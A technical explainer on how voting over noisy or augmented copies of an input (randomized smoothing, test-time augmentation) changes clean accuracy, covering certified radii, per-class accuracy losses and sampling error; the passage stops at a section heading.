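# How voting over perturbed copies of an input changes accuracy on clean inputs

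## What it means to vote over perturbed copies

Voting over perturbed copies means running a machine-learning model on many slightly altered versions of one input and using a simple rule to combine the outputs into a single answer. The alteration may be random noise on the pixels of a photograph, a crop, a mirror image, or a few changed characters in a prompt. Voting doesn't require any change to the original model, called the *base model*, which gives one answer to one input.

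Much of the interest in voting comes from security. An attacker can often change an image too slightly for a human to notice and still make a classifier (a model that picks one label from a fixed list) pick the wrong label. A vote over noisy copies is harder to change, and for Gaussian noise there is a proof of how much harder. Other users only want higher accuracy. Image classifiers have averaged predictions over crops and mirror images since at least 2012, when the network of Krizhevsky and colleagues averaged over ten patches of each picture (Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, 2020, *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*). Some systems also use votes over edited prompts to detect harmful requests to language models.

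A system that votes usually cannot detect which inputs an attacker has altered, so it also applies the vote to *clean inputs*, which nobody has altered to mislead the model. For language models, these are also called benign queries. On a clean input, the vote can return the base model's answer, fix a mistake, or introduce one.

### From copies to an answer

The procedure draws perturbed copies of an input, runs the base model on each, and combines the outputs. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao and Gong, 2017) describes a simple early version. Cao and Gong scaled every pixel to lie between 0 and 1 and drew random points from a small cube around the image, so each pixel moved by at most r. An existing network labelled every point, and the most frequent label became the answer. In one test, they drew 10,000 points around a handwritten 0,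 with r = 0.3, and the network labelled almost all of them 0.

Most later work uses Gaussian noise in place of the cube. This is *randomized smoothing*, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Each copy is x + ε, where x is the input and ε adds an independent, normally distributed number to every coordinate. Write f for the base model. The *smoothed model* g is then

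g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

N(0, σ²I) is Gaussian noise with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ, called the *noise level*, in every coordinate. P(f(x + ε) = c) is the *vote share* of class c at x, which is the probability that the base model outputs c on a random copy of x. So g returns the class with the largest vote share. The definition also applies to other perturbations, such as random crops or random character swaps, and *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) states it for an arbitrary distribution of copies.

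Nobody can compute a neural network's vote shares exactly, so a real system draws a finite number of perturbed copies and counts the answers. Some versions abstain when the count is too close to decide the answer reliably. The system therefore only approximates the smoothed model, which uses the exact vote shares.

Because g counts answers, a copy the base model labels "cat" with 51% confidence weighs as much as one it labels "cat" with 99%. This is a hard vote. A soft vote averages the class probabilities over the copies and picks the class with the highest average, which can give a different result. Suppose three copies of a photograph get "cat" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, with the remainder on "dog". The hard vote picks cat, two to one, but the average probability of cat is only 0.40, so the soft vote picks dog.

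Papers often blur the distinction between voting and averaging, as *It's Simplex!* (2023) points out. For example, *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) describes g as a majority vote but writes it as an average over output distributions. (The two coincide when every output puts all its weight on one class.) *Test-time augmentation*, which combines predictions over mild transformations such as flips and crops, usually averages. Shanmugam and colleagues average logits, the raw scores a network computes before turning them into probabilities, which can produce a different winner from either voting or averaging probabilities.

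### What the certified radius promises

The attraction of Gaussian noise is a theorem. Suppose class A has the largest vote share at x, namely pA, and the runner-up has pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A for every input that lies closer to x than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

R is the *certified radius*, measured as Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below z. Φ⁻¹ does the reverse, converting a probability to a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. With the same σ, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, it is about 1.16. An attacker limited to a distance of 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

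In the two-class proof, moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. We know only that f classifies a fraction pA of the original cloud as A. The worst base model consistent with this has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and its vote share for A after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the move. This share is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the formula above with pB = 1 − pA. Because f could be this worst model, nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still builds on the same kind of bound, which depends on the vote share, the noise and the size of the change, regardless of the model's architecture or the content of the input.

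The formula does not include the correct label, so the theorem guarantees only that g's answer stays the same near x, even if that answer is wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme case of a classifier that ignores its input and always favours the same class with a share of 0.75. It has a certificate at every point but low accuracy.

Milder cases are common. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues took a vote over 10,000 copies of each image at σ = 0.25. Their procedure returned the right label for 69% of the images. For another 30%, it returned a wrong label that was g's answer according to a larger vote. Because these wrong labels won the vote, the formula also gives them a radius above zero.

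For this reason researchers usually report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs on which g is both right and provably stable out to a given distance. An average radius can mislead if it leaves out misclassified inputs. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) computed the average with and without them on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. As σ rose from 0.12 to 3.00, the average radius of the correctly classified images rose from 0.34 to 1.80. When they included misclassified images with a radius of zero, the average rose from 0.28 to a peak of about 0.5, then fell to 0.32.

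### Three accuracies

*Clean accuracy* is the share of clean inputs that a model answers correctly. A vote involves two models, hence two clean accuracies, and there is a third figure that people easily take for one of them. With y for the correct label of x:

- Base clean accuracy is P(f(x) = y). The base model sees the unaltered input once.
- Single-copy accuracy is P(f(x + ε) = y). The base model sees one perturbed copy in place of the clean input.
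- Smoothed clean accuracy is P(g(x) = y). The vote decides.

Testing a network on one noisy copy of each image measures single-copy accuracy, which is the average vote share of the correct label. Smoothed clean accuracy, the accuracy of the vote, is the fraction of inputs on which the correct label has the largest vote share, regardless of its margin. Single-copy accuracy can therefore be much higher or lower than smoothed clean accuracy.

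If the correct label has a vote share of 0.6 on every input in a test set, single-copy accuracy is 60% and smoothed clean accuracy is 100%. If the correct label instead has a share of 1.0 on half the inputs and 0.4 on the other half, where a single wrong label takes the remaining 0.6, single-copy accuracy rises to 70% but smoothed clean accuracy falls to 50%. Voting can correct scattered errors, but not an error that the base model makes on most copies of the same input.

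### Corrections and corruptions

Even the right pair of accuracies hides something. A *correction* is a clean input that the base model gets wrong and the aggregate gets right. A *corruption* is a clean input that the base model gets right and the aggregate gets wrong. Every input is one of these, or else both models are right on it, or both are wrong. Base clean accuracy is the both-right share plus the corruptions, and smoothed clean accuracy is the both-right share plus the corrections. Subtracting one from the other gives

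smoothed clean accuracy − base clean accuracy = correction rate − corruption rate,

with both rates taken over all clean inputs. The identity holds for soft votes as well, and for votes that abstain, provided that an abstention counts as a failure to answer correctly.

Ten invented photographs show what the net figure leaves out:

| Input | Correct label | Base model | Vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
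| 1 | cat | cat | cat | both right |
| 2 | cat | cat | dog | corruption |
| 3 | dog | dog | dog | both right |
| 4 | dog | fox | dog | correction |
| 5 | fox | fox | fox | both right |
| 6 | fox | dog | dog | both wrong, same answer |
| 7 | cat | cat | cat | both right |
| 8 | dog | dog | fox | corruption |
| 9 | fox | cat | fox | correction |
| 10 | cat | dog | fox | both wrong, different answers |

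The base model and the vote each get six answers right, so accuracy stays at 60%, but half of the answers changed. The vote corrected two wrong answers and made two right answers wrong, leaving the total the same. On input 10, it replaced one wrong answer with another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

A vote can match the base network's accuracy on clean inputs and still change individual answers. Cao and Gong widened their cube step by step on clean validation images and stopped just before the vote became less accurate than the base network. They then reported the same accuracy on clean test images with and without the vote. That is good evidence that the vote corrected about as many answers as it made wrong, but it doesn't show that the answers stayed the same. Two models that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on as many as 20% of them.

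A net gain can hide corruptions in the same way. The terms corrected and corrupted come from Shanmugam and colleagues, who criticize earlier work for looking only at the net improvement. Averaging over 30 flipped, cropped and rescaled versions of each ImageNet picture raised the accuracy of ResNet-18, a small standard network, from 69.4% to 71.0%. But when averaging changed a label, the new label was wrong a little over a third of the time. Ignoring changes from one wrong label to another, that means very roughly 3.5% of pictures were corrected and just under 2% were corrupted.

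### Which comparison measures which cost

The identity compares voting with a base model, which in randomized smoothing can be either a network trained only on clean images or one trained on noisy images. A network trained only on clean images tends to do badly on noisy ones. Cohen and colleagues explain that an image has so many coordinates that Gaussian noise puts almost every copy far from the original, and at moderately high noise levels the noisy images barely overlap with natural ones. Ordinary training therefore doesn't include images like the copies the network will have to vote on. The usual remedy is *noise-augmented training*, which adds the same kind of noise to the training images. This produces a new base model with its own accuracy on clean images.

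| Starting point | End point | What the difference in clean accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary model, no vote | noise-trained model, vote | retraining and vote together |
| ordinary model, no vote | noise-trained model, no vote | retraining alone |
| noise-trained model, no vote | same model, vote | the vote alone |
| ordinary model, no vote | same model, vote | the vote alone, on a model unprepared for noise |

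The second and third rows add up to the first. Someone deciding whether to deploy a smoothed model probably wants the first, since it measures the defence's total effect on clean accuracy. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, analyse this quantity as excess risk, which is the error rate of the noise-trained, smoothed model minus that of the original. They also set the noise levels for training and voting separately, so one can be varied while the other is held fixed. Someone asking how voting alone changes accuracy on clean inputs needs the third row or the fourth.

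The accuracies in those two rows can differ greatly. Mohapatra and colleagues ran the fourth comparison on CIFAR-10. The ordinary model's median per-class accuracy was 91% without noise or a vote, and 0% with a vote at σ = 0.25. At the same noise level, Cohen and colleagues got a smoothed clean accuracy of 77% over all classes from a noise-trained model. The accuracy lost to voting therefore depends on the base model. Retraining lowers clean accuracy compared with an ordinary model that does not vote, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists this loss among the method's limitations. But retraining greatly raises clean accuracy compared with an ordinary model that does vote.

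In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) tested the effects of noise-augmented training and voting separately. They smoothed networks trained with and without noise augmentation, and compared noise-trained networks with and without the vote. As they raised the noise level, accuracy collapsed earlier in the networks trained without noise augmentation.

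Counts of corrections and corruptions need the same care. Two separately trained networks disagree on some inputs even without voting, so some of the differences counted between a noise-trained smoothed model and an ordinary network are not caused by the vote. Test-time augmentation mostly avoids this problem because it uses the same model with and without voting.

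## When the vote gives a different answer from the original input

A base model divides the input space into *decision regions*, one for each class. The "cat" region contains every input that the model labels "cat", including images that are mostly noise. The vote share of "cat" at x is the fraction of the noise cloud around x that lands in this region. The original answer depends only on which region x is in, so the vote gives a different answer when a larger fraction of the cloud lands in another region than in x's own. This assumes a fixed base model and exact vote shares, so that no difference comes from an unlucky draw of copies.

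### A flat boundary changes nothing

A two-class linear classifier computes wᵀx + b, a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant, and answers +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its boundary is flat, so each class is a half-space, the region on one side of the boundary. Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing such a classifier does not change any of its answers, whatever the value of σ.

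The proof is short. On a noisy copy, the score becomes wᵀx + b + wᵀε. The last term is a weighted sum of independent normal numbers, so it is also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖. Hence

vote share of +1 at x = Φ((wᵀx + b) / (σ‖w‖)).

This is above one half exactly when wᵀx + b is positive, which is also when the base model answers +1. The noise raises the score as often as it lowers it, so it cannot change the majority's answer.

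More noise makes the vote closer. For an input at distance 0.5 from the boundary, the share of noisy copies that get the original answer falls from 0.98 at σ = 0.25 to 0.69 at σ = 1. Single-copy accuracy can fall a lot in this case while the vote's accuracy stays the same. The formula gives a certified radius of 0.5, the true distance to the boundary, at both noise levels.

The result needs exactly two classes. A linear classifier with three classes picks the class with the highest score, and the region for one class can be a strip between the other two. Smoothing changes the strip, so the vote can give a different answer from the original input.

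### A class that holds only an interval

Suppose the input is a single number. The base model answers A from −1 to 1 and B everywhere else. A's vote share at x is the probability that x + ε lands in the interval:

vote share of A at x = Φ((1 − x)/σ) − Φ((−1 − x)/σ).

The smoothed model answers A wherever this is above one half.

| σ | A's vote share at x = 0 | Where the vote returns A |
|---|---|---|
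| 0.5 | 0.954 | −1.00 to 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.683 | −0.93 to 0.93 |
| 1.2 | 0.595 | −0.80 to 0.80 |
| 1.4 | 0.525 | −0.48 to 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 0.495 | nowhere |

At the right-hand edge, x = 1, with σ = 1, half of the copies move right and leave the interval. Most of the others land inside it, but about 2% of all copies move so far left that they pass −1. A's share is therefore 0.477, and B wins. At σ = 0.5, a copy would have to move four standard deviations to pass −1, so almost none do. With little noise, each edge behaves like the flat boundary of a linear classifier, and the interval hardly moves.

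The centre of A's interval is the last point to change as σ grows, because an interval of fixed width contains the largest share of a bell curve when the curve is centred on it, as Cohen and colleagues prove. A's share at the centre is 2Φ(1/σ) − 1, which drops to one half when 1/σ = Φ⁻¹(0.75), or σ ≈ 1.48. Above that level, the smoothed model returns B for every input. The loss is abrupt, with A keeping 93% of its interval at σ = 1 and a little under half at σ = 1.4, then losing the rest before σ = 1.5.

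Distance from the boundary does not protect an input here, because the outcome depends on the size of the region compared with the noise. The point x = 0 is as deep inside A as an input can be, and its answer still changes. Next to a flat boundary, an input can be very close to the other class and keep its answer at any σ.

The certificate gives no sign that the vote has changed the base model's answer. At σ = 1.5 and x = 0, B has a share of 0.505, so the formula certifies a radius of about 0.02 for B, even though the base model does not answer B anywhere near x. Cohen and colleagues use the same construction to show how much a certificate can understate the true radius, which is infinite here because the smoothed model answers B everywhere.

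A class with a small region can keep winning the vote at higher σ when it has more rivals, because they split the opposing votes. If the right-hand side belongs to B and the left-hand side to a third class, C, then A wins at the centre until σ ≈ 2.32. For c classes and an interval of half-width R, Mohapatra and colleagues show that the class cannot win anywhere once σ exceeds R/Φ⁻¹(1/2 + 1/(2c)). When R = 1, this gives 1.48 for two classes and 2.32 for three, the same values as above.

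### The same change can correct or corrupt

This calculation does not use the correct label. Suppose that a tenth of all inputs fall between −1 and 1, and that B is right for all the others. If B is also right inside the interval, the base model, which answers A there, scores 90%, and the vote at σ = 1.5 scores 100%. If A is right inside the interval, the base model scores 100% and the vote scores 90%. The vote shares and the changed answers are the same in both cases, so whether the changes are corrections or errors depends only on the correct labels.

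Real networks could plausibly contain both kinds of region. A network that memorised one mislabelled photograph might have a small "dog" region inside its "cat" region, and a vote that removed it would correct an error. A genuine class whose members all look alike might also occupy a small region, and the vote would remove that too, replacing correct answers with wrong ones.

The effect of σ on accuracy therefore depends on the sizes of the regions where the base model is right and wrong. In one dimension with two classes, a region of half-width 0.2 surrounded by the other class disappears at σ ≈ 0.30, while the interval from −1 to 1 hardly changes. If the base model's wrong regions are small and its correct regions are large, some intermediate σ removes the mistakes and changes almost no correct answers. If the sizes overlap, every σ that corrects some answers will make others wrong.

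### Bounded regions in many dimensions

Noise that is small in each coordinate can be large overall, because an image has thousands of coordinates. The squared length of the noise is a sum of d squares, each averaging σ², so the noise's typical length is about σ√d. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. At σ = 0.25, the typical noise length is about 14. For comparison, the distance from a uniform mid-grey picture to an all-black or all-white one is about 28.

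Nearly all copies lie close to this typical distance, in a thin shell around the original, so the base model's labels right next to x have almost no effect on the vote. The class with the largest share of the shell wins the vote, and a region that extends less than 14 units from x in every direction contains very little of the shell.

Mohapatra and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose that there are c classes and at least two dimensions, and that one class's region fits inside a ball of radius R. The smoothed model never returns that class once

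σ > R√c / √d.

Multiplying both sides by √d gives σ√d > R√c, so the vote never returns the class once the typical noise length is more than √c times the ball's radius.

Enlarging a class's region can only raise its vote shares, so the proof only needs to consider a class that fills the whole ball. As in the interval, that class's share is highest at the centre. Its share there is the probability that the noise is shorter than R, which is below 1/c at σ = R√c/√d. Some class always has a share of at least 1/c, so a class with a smaller share cannot win the vote.

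The bound is conservative, and regions usually vanish at a smaller σ. With two classes and R = 1, the theorem guarantees that the region has vanished by σ ≈ 0.82 in three dimensions and by σ = 0.20 in fifty. Mohapatra and colleagues computed that it actually vanishes at 0.651 and 0.141. In one dimension, a region with the same radius lasts until σ = 1.48.

A bounded region shrinks before it vanishes, in the sense that the smallest ball containing it gets smaller. This provably happens whenever σ > R√c/√(2(d − 1)). From a point on the ball's surface, at least half of the noise points outward, and much of the rest goes far enough sideways to miss the ball too. With only two classes, any amount of noise shrinks a ball-shaped region.

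The definition concerns only how far a region extends. A region with holes can shrink at its edges while its holes fill in, so some inputs enter the class as others leave. A region can also consist of small pieces scattered across the whole space. Its R is then large, and the theorem guarantees little about any one piece.

### Corners, cones and the half-space exception

Many regions are unbounded, and how voting changes them depends on more than their size. For example, class A might hold the upper right quarter of a plane, where both coordinates are positive. A copy of the point (s, s) stays in A only if both coordinates stay positive, so A's vote share is Φ(s/σ)², which is above one half only when s is greater than about 0.545σ. The input (0.3, 0.3) therefore keeps its answer at σ = 0.5 and changes to the other class at σ = 1. Voting rounds off the corner in this way, but the boundary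 barely moves far along either edge, where only one coordinate is close to zero.

Mohapatra and colleagues study the same effect for a cone in d dimensions. The tip retreats by an amount proportional to σ, but the cone never vanishes completely, because far enough from the tip it is wider than the noise. At depth s, a cone whose sides make an angle θ with its axis has a radius of s·tan θ. Sideways noise has a length of roughly σ√d, so an input has to be at a depth of about σ√d/tan θ for the vote to keep its original answer. For a CIFAR-sized input, σ = 0.25 and θ = 45°, that is about 14 units. Their theorem for two classes guarantees a retreat of at least 4.9.

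For more than two classes, they prove shrinking at high enough σ for any region that fits inside a cone with

tan θ < √((d − 1) / (2c·ln(c − 1))).

With CIFAR-10's ten classes and 3,072 dimensions, the condition holds for angles up to 83.2°. A cone that wide is nearly a half-space, which has θ = 90°. With two classes, the logarithm is zero and the condition holds for every angle below 90°. So among two-class regions that fit on one side of a flat surface, only the half-space fails to meet the condition, which agrees with the result for linear classifiers.

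When voting shrinks the region assigned to one class, neighbouring classes take over the lost area. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows this with a small network trained on points in a plane, where one class occupies a sharp wedge and another surrounds it. The wedge is clearly smaller from σ = 1, and by σ = 4 the surrounding class has taken over so much that hardly any boundary remains in view. The paper also concludes that at extreme noise levels the class with the largest volume of input space wins everywhere. For images, however, the volume that decides the vote lies mostly outside the range of valid pixel values, because Gaussian noise does not stop at those limits. A network's labels there may have little to do with what the classes look like.

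Gao and colleagues find a related loss of accuracy when they study training. They examine which decision rules a given family of models can still produce after noise blurs them. In their two-class example, the family can fit all the training points at σ = 1/8 but not at σ = 1/2, where none of the points labelled −1 receives that label. Choosing a different base model from the family would not help, because all the blurred rules are too coarse to separate those points.

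### Some classes lose far more than others

If the classes' decision regions differ in shape, smoothing should reduce accuracy more for some classes than for others. Mohapatra and colleagues tested this by measuring accuracy separately for each class.

The first tests used ordinary networks, trained without noise, and changed only the vote. Without noise or a vote, accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 78% for the worst class to 96% for the best. With a vote at σ = 0.12, accuracy was 0% for the worst class, 15% for the median and 100% for the best. At σ = 0.25, at least eight of the ten classes were at 0%, and the best was at 72%. At σ = 0.50, the zeros remained and one class scored 98%.

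Those very high scores don't show good recognition, because a network that labels almost any noisy picture "frog" will get nearly every frog right and almost everything else wrong. The vote corrects some answers in the favoured class only because it gives that answer to so many pictures. On ImageNet, accuracy fell more slowly at first. Accuracy for the median class went from 78% without noise to 52% at σ = 0.12, 10% at σ = 0.25 and 0% at σ = 0.50.

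Noise-augmented training prevents most of this collapse, but a wide gap remains. The next figures come from CIFAR-10 networks that Mohapatra and colleagues trained and smoothed at the same noise level.

| σ | Worst class | Best class | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 25.6 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 33.8 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 39.5 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 52.0 |
| 1.50 | 9.8% | 61.2% | 51.4 |
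| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 47.8 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 39.8 |

Cats were the worst class at both σ = 0.12 and σ = 1.00. Automobiles did best at the lower level and ships at the higher. The gap between the best and worst classes narrows again beyond σ = 1.00, but only because accuracy on the worst class is already near zero and can't fall much further.

Some of this inequality existed before smoothing, since the ordinary network already had a gap of 18 points. The table gives no per-class accuracies for the noise-trained networks without the vote, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from voting and how much from retraining.

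*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* also reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 becomes more uneven across classes as σ rises. The standard deviation of class accuracies, averaged over eight runs, rose from 7.6 points at σ = 0.12 to 12.2 at σ = 0.50. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that networks classify almost perfectly, it stayed below one point at the same noise levels. A high σ alone does not create large inequality if the classes remain easy to tell apart under noise.

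*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes. The smoothed model was right on 64.8% of images overall and on 26% in the class tested as the worst. The paper's CIFAR-10 results show that overall accuracy can be a poor guide to accuracy in the worst class. Two networks at σ = 0.50, one of them also trained against attacks, had certified accuracies of 59.4% and 59.6% at a radius of 0.12, but 36% and 26% in their worst classes. With 50 test images per class, that difference is only five pictures, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

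Voting can also lose accuracy by abstaining, without changing the answer. A class can win the vote with a share of only 0.4, but the certification procedure that Cohen and colleagues introduced abstains unless it can show that one class has more than half. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* reports abstentions and wrong answers separately for this procedure. Between σ = 0.12 and σ = 1.00, abstentions rose from 3.8% to 29.0% of inputs and wrong answers from 14.8% to 23.8%, so about three quarters of the extra failures were abstentions. A larger σ spreads the votes over more classes, so the leading class's share often falls below one half before another class overtakes it.

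### Whether training can restore the balance

Noise-augmented training partly counteracts shrinking, because the noisy copies around each training image push the boundary of its class outward. Mohapatra and colleagues argue that compact classes gain most, because more of their images lie near a boundary. But the gain from training doesn't exactly cancel the later loss from voting, and training can push the boundary too far.

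In a one-dimensional example, half of the data sits at 0 and belongs to class 1. Most of class 2 sits at a nearby point on the left, but a few of its members sit far enough to the right to pull the class's average position to the right of 0. Heavy noise blurs the clusters together, so the trained classifier depends mainly on the average position and assigns the whole left side to class 1, including the point where most of class 2 sits. With the data scaled to a length of 1, this happens at σ ≈ 0.7. The error comes from the noise-trained base model, which already misclassifies those clean inputs, and the vote repeats it.

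Standard training draws one noisy copy of an image each time it uses the image, which gives a crude estimate of the average over all possible noise. Mohapatra and colleagues tested whether a better estimate would reduce the inequality in accuracy between classes. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with 10, 25 and 50 noisy points per image. Each entry gives the accuracy of the worst and best class after smoothing.

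| Noisy points per image | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard) | 67–94% | 55–90% | 46–84% | 22–73% |
| 10 | 76–96% | 68–92% | 51–84% | 28–74% |
| 25 | 78–96% | 65–93% | 52–81% | 27–72% |
| 50 | 68–97% | 48–84% | 0–87% | 3–64% |

Using 10 samples improved accuracy on the worst class at every noise level, by 13 percentage points at σ = 0.25 but only 6 at σ = 1.00. Using 25 added little. With 50, the worst class did worse than with 10 at every noise level, and at σ = 0.50 its accuracy was 0%. Mohapatra and colleagues blame the way people add noise in training rather than the number of samples. The results up to 25 samples support them, since the gap between classes stays wide as the estimate improves. The result at 50 is harder to interpret, because a fall from 52% to 0% might also mean that training itself went wrong, and there are no repeated runs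 to check this.

Jin and colleagues try to raise the worst class's accuracy directly. They tabulate how often the smoothed model mistakes each class for each other class, and calculate which mistakes contribute most to the table's largest eigenvalue, a number that limits how bad the worst class can be. They then train the model further, penalising those mistakes more heavily. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy on the worst class rose from 26% to 32%, or three more correct pictures out of 50, and overall accuracy rose from 64.8% to 65.0%. Gains were similar in size on CIFAR-10 at several noise levels, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the worst class stayed far behind the average.

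### What the theorems leave out

Real decision regions are neither balls nor cones, and the theorems cover other shapes only by enclosing them in a ball or cone. For a trained network, the radius R in the formula is unknown. All valid images lie inside a ball of radius √d/2 around mid-grey. If a class's region also fitted inside that ball, then by the theorem for ten classes the vote would never return that class once σ reached about 1.58, whatever the dimension. But the best CIFAR-10 class still had an accuracy of 41% at σ = 3.00, so its region must extend well beyond the space of valid images, as one might expect after training with such heavy noise.

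The theorems also describe how regions change, but accuracy depends on where the inputs are. A region can shrink a lot without losing any correct answers, or shrink slightly and lose many because inputs are clustered near its edge. In the interval example, suppose that every input that truly belongs to A lies between −0.4 and 0.4. At σ = 1.4, A's interval has shrunk by more than half, but the vote still classifies all of these inputs correctly. At σ = 1.5, it misclassifies all of them.

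No one has shown that cats do badly because their region is compact. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* gives this explanation and describes the region for ships as one that bulges outward and grows. The class accuracies are consistent with this, but also with a simpler account in which noise hides the fine detail that separates a cat from a dog, while a ship on blue water stays recognisable. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this loss of information with a picture that, at σ = 0.5, keeps much more recognisable content when it is 224 pixels wide than when it is 56. If noise removes the detail needed to recognise cats, even the best possible classifier would lose accuracy on them, and reshaping the decision regions could recover only part of the loss.

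## What a limited number of copies adds

A vote can return the wrong label for two reasons. The smoothed model may be wrong, because a wrong label has the largest vote share at that input. Or the smoothed model may be right, but the system happens to draw copies on which another label wins. Drawing more copies reduces only this *sampling error*, so the system matches the smoothed model more often, whether or not the smoothed model is right.

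### A majority of a few copies

Suppose that an input has two possible labels and the right one has a vote share of 0.6. With 5 copies, the right label wins if it gets 3, 4 or 5 votes, which has probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

The same calculation works for other shares and other numbers of copies. Odd numbers avoid ties.

| Copies | Right label wins, share 0.6 | Right label wins, share 0.51 | Right label wins, share 0.4 |
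|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 52% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 53% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 2% |
| 10,001 | 100% | 98% | 0% |

The column for 0.4 mirrors the column for 0.6. With more copies, the vote is more likely to match the smoothed model's answer, but at a share of 0.4 that answer is wrong.

Close votes take many copies to settle. With n copies, the counted share typically differs from the true share, p, by about √(p(1 − p)/n), so a vote with a tenth of the margin needs about a hundred times as many copies. For example, 10,001 copies settle a vote with a true share of 0.51 about as reliably as 101 copies settle one with a true share of 0.6.

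### Why the arithmetic fails for a whole test set

Single-copy accuracy on a test set is an average over inputs, so using it in this formula as the vote share of every input can give a wrong prediction. For example, if the right label has a share of 0.9 on half the inputs and 0.4 on the other half, again with two labels, single-copy accuracy is 65%. The last column below shows what the formula predicts if every input has a share of 0.65.

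| Copies | Inputs with share 0.9 | Inputs with share 0.4 | Whole test set | Prediction from 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 97% | 35% | 66% | 72% |
| 11 | 100% | 25% | 62% | 85% |
| 25 | 100% | 15% | 58% | 94% |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 51% | 100% |
| unlimited | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

In this test set, accuracy rises by about a point at 3 copies and then falls to 50% as more are added. After the first few copies, adding more can't improve accuracy on the easy inputs any further. It keeps lowering accuracy on the hard inputs because it reduces the sampling error that sometimes made the vote correct by chance.

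The formula assumes that votes are independent. This holds for a single input with a known vote share, because the system draws the noise for each copy separately. Across a test set, we don't know each input's share, so one copy's result is evidence about the other copies of that input, and errors tend to fall on copies of the same inputs. In the example, if the base model labels one copy of a random input correctly, it has a 75% chance of labeling another copy of that input correctly. If it gets the first copy wrong, the chance is 47%.

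To predict the accuracy of a vote, one needs the distribution of vote shares over the test set.

### Answering only when the vote is clear

Cohen and colleagues give a procedure, PREDICT, that limits sampling error by abstaining. It has four steps:

1. Draw n noisy copies of the input and run the base model on each.
2. Count the answers and take the two labels with the most votes. Call their counts nA and nB.
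3. Ignore all other labels, and calculate how often nA + nB tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as nA to nB.
4. If that probability is at most α, return the leading label. Otherwise, abstain.

With probability at least 1 − α, where the user chooses α, PREDICT either abstains or returns the smoothed model's answer. It returns a different label only if that label leads in the sample by enough to pass the coin test. A smaller α makes such errors rarer and abstentions more common.

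With α = 0.001 and 100 votes split between two labels, PREDICT returns the leading label at 67 to 33 and abstains at 66 to 34. With 1,000 votes, the leading label needs about 55%, and with 10,000 about 52%. It doesn't need a majority if the other votes are scattered. For example, PREDICT returns a label with 40 of 100 votes when the runner-up has 12 and the remaining 48 are spread thinly over other labels.

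The earlier ImageNet result, for 10,000 copies at σ = 0.25, came from PREDICT with α = 0.001. Cohen and colleagues also ran PREDICT with fewer copies. The last column is calculated from their results and excludes abstentions.

| Copies | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, among answered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 70% |

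(A sentence in the paper's appendix puts abstentions at 4% for 10,000 copies, but the appendix table and the main text both have 1%.)

Even with only 100 copies, PREDICT returned a different label from a vote over 100,000 copies in 0% of cases, rounded to the nearest percentage point. Sampling error showed up almost entirely as abstentions.

Raising the number of copies per image from 100 to 10,000 cut the abstention rate by 11 percentage points. Accuracy rose by only 4 points and the rate of wrong answers rose by 7, so most abstentions at 100 copies were on images that the smoothed model gets wrong. The time per image rose from 0.15 seconds to 15 seconds.

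### How to count an abstention

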